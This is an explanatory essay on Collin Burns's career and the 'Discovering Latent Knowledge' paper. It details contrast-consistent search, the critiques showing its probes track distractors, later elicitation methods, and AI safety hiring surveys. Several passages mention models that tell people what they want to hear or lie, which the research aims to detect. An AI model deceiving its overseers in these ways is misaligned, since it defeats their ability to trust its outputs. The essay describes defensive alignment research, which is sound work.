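# Can one research paper get you a job in AI safety? The case of Collin Burns and "Discovering Latent Knowledge"

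## What the record shows about Burns, the paper and his jobs

Collin Burns is a machine learning researcher who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In December 2022, while he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, he published "Discovering Latent Knowledge" with Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. The paper is about how to find out what a language model "knows" without labelled answers. By July 2023 he was leading a research effort at OpenAI. A reader might infer from this sequence that one strong public result can outweigh credentials when AI companies choose safety researchers.

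A public result here means a paper, post, dataset or piece of code that anyone, including the person hiring, can read and judge. A credential is a sign of ability that rests on someone else's judgement, such as a degree, a well-known supervisor, a past employer or a list of earlier publications. The two overlap in practice, because a paper accepted by a good conference is a public result to a hirer who works through its experiments and a credential to one who notes only that it was accepted.

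The job was in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. It works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to prepare for AI systems so much smarter than people that human raters could not judge their behaviour. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, described the plan that month in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to work out how to align smarter systems. Leike gave the project four years and said OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team had about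 20 people, so anyone leading part of its work held a prominent position.

### Before the paper

In 2015 Burns set the official world record for a single solve of the Rubik's Cube, at 5.25 seconds. Well before December 2022, he was also second author on three AI papers, each with Dan Hendrycks as first author and Steinhardt as last, the place that machine learning papers usually keep for the senior researcher. One of them, *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, is from 2020. The other two, which Burns's website lists as 2021 papers, each introduced a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, or MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. For several years AI companies routinely quoted scores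 on both when they released new models, so people at those companies knew the benchmarks well, though they may not have known that Burns worked on them.

All of this came before his doctoral work or at its very start. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, described Burns as an incoming Berkeley PhD student when it named him to the 2021 class of its AI fellowship. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that lists the grants, Open Philanthropy picked five fellows from more than 397 applicants, a little over 1%, and recommended about $1.3 million for the five over five years. It chose them for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and for wanting to focus their research on the long-term effects of AI. So a committee with an interest in AI risk had picked Burns more than a year before the paper that supposedly made his name.

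At Berkeley he worked with Klein, who studies natural language processing, and with Steinhardt, his co-author from the benchmark papers. His supervisors, fellowship and publications made him a strong candidate for a research job at an AI company by conventional standards, and the only conventional credential he lacked was a doctorate.

### The paper and its reception

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a direction inside a model that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. The team wanted a way around this weakness in ordinary training. If the model still keeps some internal record of what is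 true, a researcher might be able to read it directly. Burns and Ye are equal first authors, and the team released its code.

Burns also wrote a companion post on an online forum for alignment researchers, explaining why such methods might keep working on models smarter than people and where they might fail. The conference paper mostly leaves out this larger argument. He made the case again in a long podcast interview as a second-year student, arguing that human feedback would stop being useful once evaluators could no longer judge what a model was doing. He thought that much theoretical work on alignment was hard to verify and that much experimental work had little bearing on future systems, and he wanted more people to start from first principles. Anyone hiring in early 2023 could read Burns's results and also hear how he chose his problems.

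Alignment researchers received the paper warmly. Others in the field recall that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited by it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in the study of AI risk who judges most work on it harshly, called it "Very Dignified Work!" The timing probably helped, because the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had recently published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. The report treated the problem as theoretical and asked for solutions that would hold in the worst case. Burns and his colleagues turned it into something researchers could test on existing models, at a time when many people were looking for a way to start working on it. Later researchers found serious faults in the method, but anyone hiring in the first half of 2023 had mainly the paper and its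 early reception to judge by.

The paper's acknowledgements show that well-placed people knew Burns and his project before the paper was public. Burns and his co-authors thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early in the project. They also thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for discussions of its longer-term impact. Christiano co-wrote the report on latent knowledge and, with Leike and others, an influential 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Hendrycks and Steinhardt had written a 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. None of this proves that anybody recommended Burns for a job.

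### At OpenAI

The earliest firm evidence of what Burns did at OpenAI is in Leike's interview with Filan. A recently formed group within the superalignment team worked on generalization, meaning how a model behaves on cases unlike those in its training, and Leike said that "especially Collin Burns has been spearheading" it. Some secondary listings give 2024 as the year Burns joined OpenAI, but Leike's remark shows that he was there earlier.

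The subject was close to that of the CCS paper. Leike explained to Filan that human feedback rewards whatever sounds true to the human, so it may teach a model to say what people want to hear. He hoped work on generalization might offer a way to extract the model's own best beliefs, but said nobody had yet shown that it would. He also said he had originally planned to avoid relying on this kind of generalization because researchers understood it poorly, and he credited Sutskever with raising the question often. Burns was therefore leading new research on a problem he had already argued about in public, which fits the claim better than a routine junior post would.

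The group published its main result in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether a weak supervisor can draw out the full ability of a stronger student. No superhuman model was available to study, so they let a small model stand in for the human. The experiment had these steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label fresh examples, mistakes included.
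2. Train a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They then computed the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered:

*PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best achievable score − supervisor's score)*

A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Burns and Izmailov (2024) gave an example in which a model at the level of GPT-2 scored about 62% and GPT-4, trained on correct labels, scored about 90%. A student that scored 76% would have recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered half the gap on language tasks when it learned from the weaker model's labels. When the researchers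 changed the training objective so that GPT-4 could keep its own confident predictions where they differed from its teacher's, it recovered nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most relevant to training with human feedback. The researchers presented their techniques as proofs of concept.

Burns is listed first among the paper's twelve authors, ten of whom are labelled primary authors. Burns and his colleagues describe the work as a joint project of the generalization group, so the order of names alone would be weak evidence that he led it, but it agrees with what Leike had said five months earlier. They suggest that future methods might look for properties such as logical consistency and whether the right answer is "salient" to the model, both of which Burns had explored in the CCS paper at Berkeley. In a personal note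 at the end, he thanks Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Christiano for "many formative discussions over the years".

### Why OpenAI hired him

Burns, Leike and OpenAI do not appear to have publicly explained the hire or given its date. In a short biography for the forum talk in February 2024, OpenAI said only that Burns had been a PhD student at Berkeley before he joined. The biography of his co-presenter, Pavel Izmailov, gives the year Izmailov defended his thesis. Burns started his PhD in 2021 and was at OpenAI by July 2023, so he almost certainly left without finishing it.

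That leaves a window of about seven months for the move, since the CCS paper still lists Berkeley as his affiliation in December 2022 and he had moved by the time Leike spoke. The idea that the paper got him the job is an inference from this timing, the enthusiasm of OpenAI's alignment team and the similarity between the two research topics. The inference is reasonable, because a student two years into a doctorate does not usually take charge of a new research direction at a leading AI company, and something must have persuaded Leike and Sutskever that he could.

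But the same facts fit other explanations nearly as well. OpenAI might have wanted Burns anyway because he had co-written MMLU and MATH, or a trusted colleague might have recommended him. Conversations about the job could even have begun before the paper came out, since people at the companies already knew of the project. Most likely several of these things contributed, and the paper made a well-regarded student the obvious person to work on one particular problem. If so, his credentials had already made him a plausible hire, and the paper determined what he would work on and how soon. His case cannot show how much the paper would have helped an author without those credentials.

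### Anthropic and the government post

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024 after Leike resigned, and Burns had left by August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names him among a series of departures that had cut the company's long-term safety staff from about 30 to 16, by the count of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Burns's LinkedIn profile shows him at Anthropic from December 2024. This second move is little evidence of whether one paper can get someone a job, because by then he also had a senior role at OpenAI and a second well-known publication on his record.

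In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most advanced AI models for risks to national security. He was out within days. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post account based on anonymous sources. They said Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday because officials objected to his time at Anthropic. They also said some senior White House figures had not heard of his selection in advance. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration, having told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

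The Commerce Department gave a blander version to Mitchell (2026), reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still completing the entry process when the department selected Chris Fall, a scientist who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The two versions conflict on whether Burns had begun work, but they do not strictly conflict on the reason, since the department gave none. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, had no doubt that the cause was Anthropic, and said Burns had given up valuable stock in the company and moved across the country for the job. Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

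Neither account contains a complaint about Burns's research. If the anonymous officials are right, he lost this post because of a past employer, despite everything he had published, though having worked there would have helped him at almost any AI company. But political officials made that decision, and choosing the head of an agency is different from hiring a colleague for a research team.

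## What the paper showed, and what later research made of it

If the CCS paper persuaded OpenAI to hire Burns, it did so by proposing a way around a problem with training models on human text and human ratings. A model trained this way may learn to output what people believe even when it has the information to do better. Burns and colleagues argued that building larger models probably would not help, because the problem comes from what the training rewards.

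Burns and his colleagues looked instead at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. To recognise truth without labelled answers, they relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features inside a model to follow this rule, and most of the later criticism concerns that expectation.

### How the method works

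CCS starts with a set of yes-no questions. The researcher does not need to know the answers.

1. Build contrast pairs. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a pair, and exactly one of them is true.
2. Record the activations. Run both versions through the model and save its activations at the end of each text.
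3. Normalize the two sets separately. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example, then do the same for the "No" examples. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. The researcher reads this number as the probability that the statement is true. The language model itself does not change.

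Call the probabilities for the two versions p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

*loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The squared minimum is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two statements a probability near 0. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to every statement would be perfectly consistent but uninformative, and its loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

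To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the example, so the answer is "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and his co-authors used whichever reading scored better on the test questions, which requires knowing some of the correct answers. They outlined a way to avoid this by using statements joined with "and". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) later used that kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

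### Results and stated limits

The team tested CCS on six language models and ten question-answering datasets, which covered tasks such as common-sense reasoning and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They mainly compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without any worked examples. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and zero-shot prompting 67.2%. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

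CCS beat prompting by almost 13 points on a model called T5 but did about 2 points worse on another, RoBERTa. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of what the activations contained. Still, a CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked on quite different ones, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of a single task.

Another experiment came closer to the paper's purpose. The researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have recovered knowledge that the model's answers no longer reflected, but the wrong answers in the prompt may not have caused the drop. The team reported in a footnote that models behaved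 much the same when the opening questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have confused UnifiedQA. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about models that say false things.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged other limits. CCS can work only if a model evaluates whether a given sentence is true and represents the result in a suitable form, and they did not know when models do this. They had not tested CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test. The method handled only questions with two clear-cut answers. Burns also said at the time that the paper did not show how to separate what a model believes from what a person would say. He expected that further logical constraints could solve this.

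### What the probes were finding

In an early criticism, *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Scott Emmons (2023) credited the accuracy of CCS mainly to its contrast pairs. He noticed that other researchers usually explained CCS by its loss and hardly mentioned the pairs. Yet *Discovering Latent Knowledge* had itself compared CCS with simpler methods that used the same pairs without the new loss. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, reached 97% of the accuracy of CCS when applied to the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair. A related clustering method reached 98%.

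Emmons also explained why the results were so close. If X and Y are the scores that some direction gives to the two halves of a pair, then after normalization:

*Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]*

The variance is large when the scores are extreme and opposite in sign, that is, confident and consistent. PCA therefore optimizes for nearly the same thing as the CCS loss. Emmons's argument makes the loss seem much less important, but he thought the contrast pairs were the most exciting part of the work.

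Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, where they proved that CCS need not find truth at all. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The loss is then zero for every pair, although the probe detects the property rather than truth. They also proved that any CCS probe can be converted into a detector of an arbitrary property without changing the loss, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected.

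The proofs show only that such probes exist, not that a simple linear probe could represent them or that training would find them. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, therefore ran experiments, mainly on the company's Chinchilla model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

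In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never stated her opinion on the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes learned to reproduce her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a researcher could get a good or bad one by luck. PCA was less affected in this case.

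The banana result puzzled some readers, because both halves of a pair end in the same word. A plain banana detector would give both halves the same probability and so have a high loss. In the comments on the team's forum post, *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a member of the team explained that the probe had learned a combination, giving a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". Normalization removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves this combination in place.

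By the time of their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues had tried to build a deception detector with CCS and were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment. They were 70% confident of the same for unsupervised methods that rely on consistency in general. Their main reason was that a model trained on the writing of many people probably represents many points of view, each of which is consistent. Burns had expected a model to have so few truth-like features that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, though they had no solid evidence on how many there are. They also acknowledged that the probes in the Alice experiment might have tracked whether two words in the prompt matched, which is a simpler feature than Alice's opinion.

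### Tests and repairs

The failures raised the possibility that the activations contained no usable knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tried them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe, which used contrast pairs and correct labels, recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, showing that the models retained the right answers while giving wrong ones.

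CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the examples, including those where the model's answers were wrong. The second condition is harder and closer to CCS's intended use, since a researcher who needs an unsupervised method will often not know which answers to trust. The experiment supports the idea that models hold readable knowledge much more than it supports CCS as a way of finding it.

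Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the method in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They sorted the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations, then normalized each group separately. If all the "Banana" prompts land in one group and all the "Shed" prompts in another, the distracting word no longer produces a difference for the probe to learn. In their version of the random-word test, the accuracy of CCS rose from 53% to 77%, while a probe trained on correct labels reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the accuracy of CCS rose from 56% to 77%.

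Normalizing by group did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With or without it, CCS scored about 66% when the prompt simply asked whether a claim was true and about 76% when it introduced a careful professor. A method that read the model's own knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt mentions a professor. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction effects than the DeepMind team had, and they could not reproduce the experiment about companies on three other models. The distraction effect is real, but its size seems to vary from model to model.

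*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that the original experiments had another advantage, because all of them used training sets balanced between true and false answers. It reports that CCS can fail without this balance, which is hard to arrange without knowing the answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution. This makes the method easier to interpret, but its performance is about the same.

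### The successors in 2025 and 2026

Burns returned to the subject at Anthropic. He is the eleventh of fifteen authors on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., June 2025), which is about drawing out what a model knows without human labels. Leike is the last author, and Fabien Roger, who had published a critical analysis of CCS in March 2023, is also an author. According to the paper, CCS often fails to find knowledge because many other prominent features are also logically consistent.

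Their replacement, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that has few logical contradictions and in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It does not use a probe. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. The researchers then train the model on the finished set. The predictability requirement, which CCS lacked, is meant to make all the labels follow a single concept.

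| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels are the benchmark's correct answers in the first two rows and individual people's judgements in the last. CCS did barely better than chance on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across all the model's layers. They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and on average it matched one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. When they tested ICM on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it failed completely, because nothing would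 lead the model to connect the sun with a poem's quality.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as ICM on the same datasets. One of them, which feeds a model's own predictions back to it as examples and removes contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples. With about 30,000 training examples instead of roughly 2,000, training on correct labels pulled ahead. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

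Many of the same researchers, including Roger, then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that no technique was reliable on these tests, including CCS and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of answering hard ones. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points on maths problems when the prompt contained a character who agreed with one of the solutions. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods gave labels that followed the speaker's political side more closely than the facts. Many were also about as confident about political values as about arithmetic. The tests did not cover fine-tuning methods such as full ICM. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people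 would use these methods when they had no correct answers to check against.

The broader line of research is still active. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why methods like ICM work. *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026) cites the CCS paper as early evidence that models represent truth internally, but the method it describes uses fifty labelled examples. Four years after CCS, nobody has a reliable method that works without labels when the model's most prominent feature is something other than the truth.

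### What someone hiring could learn from it

In early 2023, a hirer could see strengths in the paper that did not depend on CCS being reliable. Burns and his co-authors had picked a problem that would matter more as models improved, and they had found a way to study it with existing models and a small probe. The method was simple enough to understand in one reading, and the code was public, so a sceptical hirer could run it. The team had also published the evidence that others would use against CCS. Emmons based his argument on the paper's comparison with PCA, and the doubt about the misleading prompts comes from one of the paper's footnotes. All of this is good evidence of research ability, even after the method's failures.

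A less flattering reading is that OpenAI rewarded a result that did not last, if it hired Burns because CCS seemed to have found truth inside language models. The enthusiasm came before anyone had tested CCS with planted distractions, and it spread well beyond OpenAI. The forum curator who promoted the DeepMind team's post knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction, and the team had been excited about the method before spending a lot of time trying to make it work. A researcher with a smaller finding that held up might have attracted much less interest in the same months. Robert Huben had published reservations in December 2022, and Roger and Emmons added warnings in their analyses in March and May 2023, but the most damaging experiments appeared only after Burns was at OpenAI.

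How much this matters depends on the job. A company that wanted a working lie detector would have needed CCS to work. Burns went to OpenAI to lead new research, and for that job it mattered more that he could turn a worry about future AI systems into an experiment on current ones. He did this again with weak-to-strong generalization, and Mallen and colleagues adapted that project's measure of recovered performance for their test of CCS. His later work suggests that the ability was real, but nobody deciding whether to hire him in early 2023 had that evidence.

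## What employers say they look for

Jan Leike, who led the team that Burns joined, has twice given public advice on how to get a research job like Burns's, and his advice changed a good deal in five years. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) summarises what he told people who wanted to join him as research scientists at DeepMind, where he worked in 2018. He advised them to take a degree in computer science and mathematics, choose the harder courses, and then publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD. The paper was mainly a way to get into the PhD. He also advised them to find a supervisor with plenty of time for them and to go to the main conferences to meet future colleagues.

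By August 2023 Leike was hiring for the superalignment team and expected to add at least ten people before the end of the year. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that OpenAI didn't require a PhD even for research scientists, and he doubted that anyone considering one still had enough time. Most of the people he wanted to hire had never worked on alignment, because so few people had, and he thought a newcomer's perspective might even help. For an engineering role he would consider someone who had left another science and spent six months reimplementing machine learning papers. He said the "bigger filter" was whether candidates cared about the problem and were really good at coding and machine learning. Burns had already published on alignment, unlike most of the people Leike wanted to hire.

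Leike also described how OpenAI hired people. Candidates sent a CV and explained why they wanted the job. Those who advanced had a technical screen and an introductory chat with someone from the team, then two to four interviews on coding or machine learning and one on cultural fit. He said the steps could vary with the job and the candidate's background, so a researcher the team already admired may have had an easier time.

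A good paper would help most when an employer first reads the CV, and again in any conversation about research. It would not get a weak programmer through the coding interviews. There is a lot of evidence that a public result can win an interview, but much less that it can replace the tests that follow.

### From interview to offer

In late summer 2022, while doing a PhD in machine learning, Marius Hobbhahn picked five or six AI safety organisations to apply to and put his chance of at least one offer at about 50%. He reached the final stages at several of them but got no offer. In one final interview he could not answer detailed questions about the alignment problem, and he knew straight afterwards that he had failed. He later ran hiring at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and described both experiences in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI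 safety job market*. Several people and organisations had asked him to apply for a position or help with a project, and almost all of them mentioned one of his public blog posts as the reason, though his public writing did not get him hired in 2022.

Hobbhahn thinks the organisations that rejected him were right to choose other people. After running 70 to 100 interviews in a single year, he concluded that it is very hard to pretend to be a good machine learning engineer for an hour. He was in charge of hiring by the time he called it mostly fair, but his view is easier to believe because it also counts against his own earlier applications.

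He still strongly recommends public work. He imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They have similar backgrounds and equally good ideas, but one has spent three months completing an interpretability project and has published the code. An employer can judge that person's skill directly and see that they finish what they start. Otherwise, the employer has only a CV and perhaps three to ten hours of interviews to go on, so a small difference in experience can matter a lot.

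The public result does not have to be a paper. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a 2021 appeal for applicants, Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that safety labs "want to interview you today" if you could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code that its maintainers review before accepting) for a major machine learning library. In a shorter notice to a mailing list, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), Jones explained that all of the company's research came down to this sort of work. When a reader questioned the standard, he replied that it was only a test for engineers to apply to themselves, and he declined to discuss how Anthropic designed its interviews. His offer of an interview therefore covered people who had the ability, whether or not they had already used it in public.

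In a recent notice, Google DeepMind's safety team says it reads each CV along with a short note on why the applicant would be a good fit and wants the job. A brief screening interview follows. A fairly small number of candidates then have about four more interviews, and a very small number go on to meet particular teams. Not all applicants need research experience, but they should believe that very capable AI might come soon and could threaten humanity. The team finds this belief hard to judge from a CV, so a thoughtful post or paper on AI risk could help an applicant whose previous jobs had nothing to do with it.

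### What employers said in surveys

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that they strongly urged job-seekers to make their work public, not only in papers but in other forms such as blog posts, comments, videos and useful tools. Employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is energetic and reasonable, and public work is one of the best ways to show this.

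This is the clearest support from employers for the idea that public results matter, but it applies only loosely to jobs like Burns's. The respondents were hiring for many kinds of work, and the hardest people to recruit included chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. Several said one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough preparation, but Barnes notes that this does not apply to technical AI research. He does not say how many of the 38 recommended publishing.

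BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers mainly wanted people who could take charge of a piece of work without much help. Candidates could show this through years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects", which suggests that public results may stand in for credentials. But BlueDot describes a research lead, the closest match to what Burns did at OpenAI, as a recognised expert with several publications and collaborations. BlueDot also has an interest in the answer, since it recommends its own free course as a signal that employers respect.

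For a 2026 study by MATS, which runs a large research fellowship in AI safety, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies, and mostly discussed technical work. He concluded that the strongest evidence in a candidate's favour is that the employer, or a colleague the employer trusts, has worked with them directly. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

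Senior researchers are scarce and each can supervise only a few juniors properly, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little supervision. Hiring the wrong person is expensive, and a paper with several authors does not show how much help each of them needed. A former supervisor can tell an employer this, but the employer also has to know how that supervisor judges people. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because, in the words of one remark in the study, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

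Teichman also found that outsiders rarely get jobs turning safety research into working parts of AI companies' products by publishing. This work involves making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Nobody can study this work from outside, so a public result is weak evidence of whether its author could do it. Research roles, where people test new ideas, are more open to outsiders.

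Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, and they favor MATS, whose fellows leave with the kind of reference he says employers want. Still, they are compatible with what Barnes heard. Publishing is a good way for a stranger to get an employer's attention, and a trusted reference can make the difference once the employer is choosing between good candidates. Burns probably had both a paper and a trusted reference, since senior people in the field had discussed his project with him before he published it.

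None of these surveys compared what employers said with whom they hired. A manager can sincerely say that a PhD is unnecessary and still hire mostly people who have one.

### A dissent on writing in public

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, doubted that writing in public was a good use of most people's time. He was commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, had spent about six months trying to move into AI safety. People repeatedly told her to start writing in public, and she had the same doubt. West advised candidates to "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for", which he said usually does not involve writing. He made a partial exception for recruiters, whose skill is otherwise hard to show.

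West's objection is persuasive for operations or design, where a good blog post is weak evidence of ability. It is much less persuasive against the CCS paper, because a paper is a sample of the work researchers are paid to do, so Burns had shown success at the job by West's own test.

Later in the same discussion, West considered how to attract highly skilled applicants without putting off good ones who lack confidence. One option was to ask for referrals from people whose judgement he knew well. He thought this worked, but it meant he never hired from outside his own circle. A public result is most useful to applicants who don't have such connections.

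### Fellowships

Someone without a trusted reference can try to earn one through a fellowship, in which an established researcher supervises a newcomer for a few months. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and the mentors include staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Getting in is itself hard, as the figures for summer 2026 in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* show:

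| Stage reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went to mentors for review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Only about a quarter of applicants who reached a work test or interview received an offer.

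Before any mentor saw an application, a language model scored it. For applicants to the experimental track, the largest, MATS combined the scores like this:

*total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

It then adjusted the research score for relevance. Applicants kept the full score if their experience closely matched the projects they had applied for, 85% if the match was looser and 60% if it was distant. An applicant with a paper like Burns's, on nearly the same problem as the job, would have kept the full score.

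MATS (2026) also examined how well its selection worked across several cohorts. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal. A commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This probably understates the value of coding skill, since mentors rated only people good enough to get in. Everything in the application, including test scores, references and publications, together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

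The evidence on publications is also weaker than it sounds. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that earlier publications were the strongest predictor of later ones in two cohorts, but only 23 of the 108 fellows in those cohorts had published since. It is unsurprising that people who have written papers tend to write more.

In January 2026, Nathan Labenz interviewed Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Labenz's summary was that some tangible research output is practically required for admission. For many people, then, a first public result leads to a fellowship, which leads to better results and a reference that employers trust.

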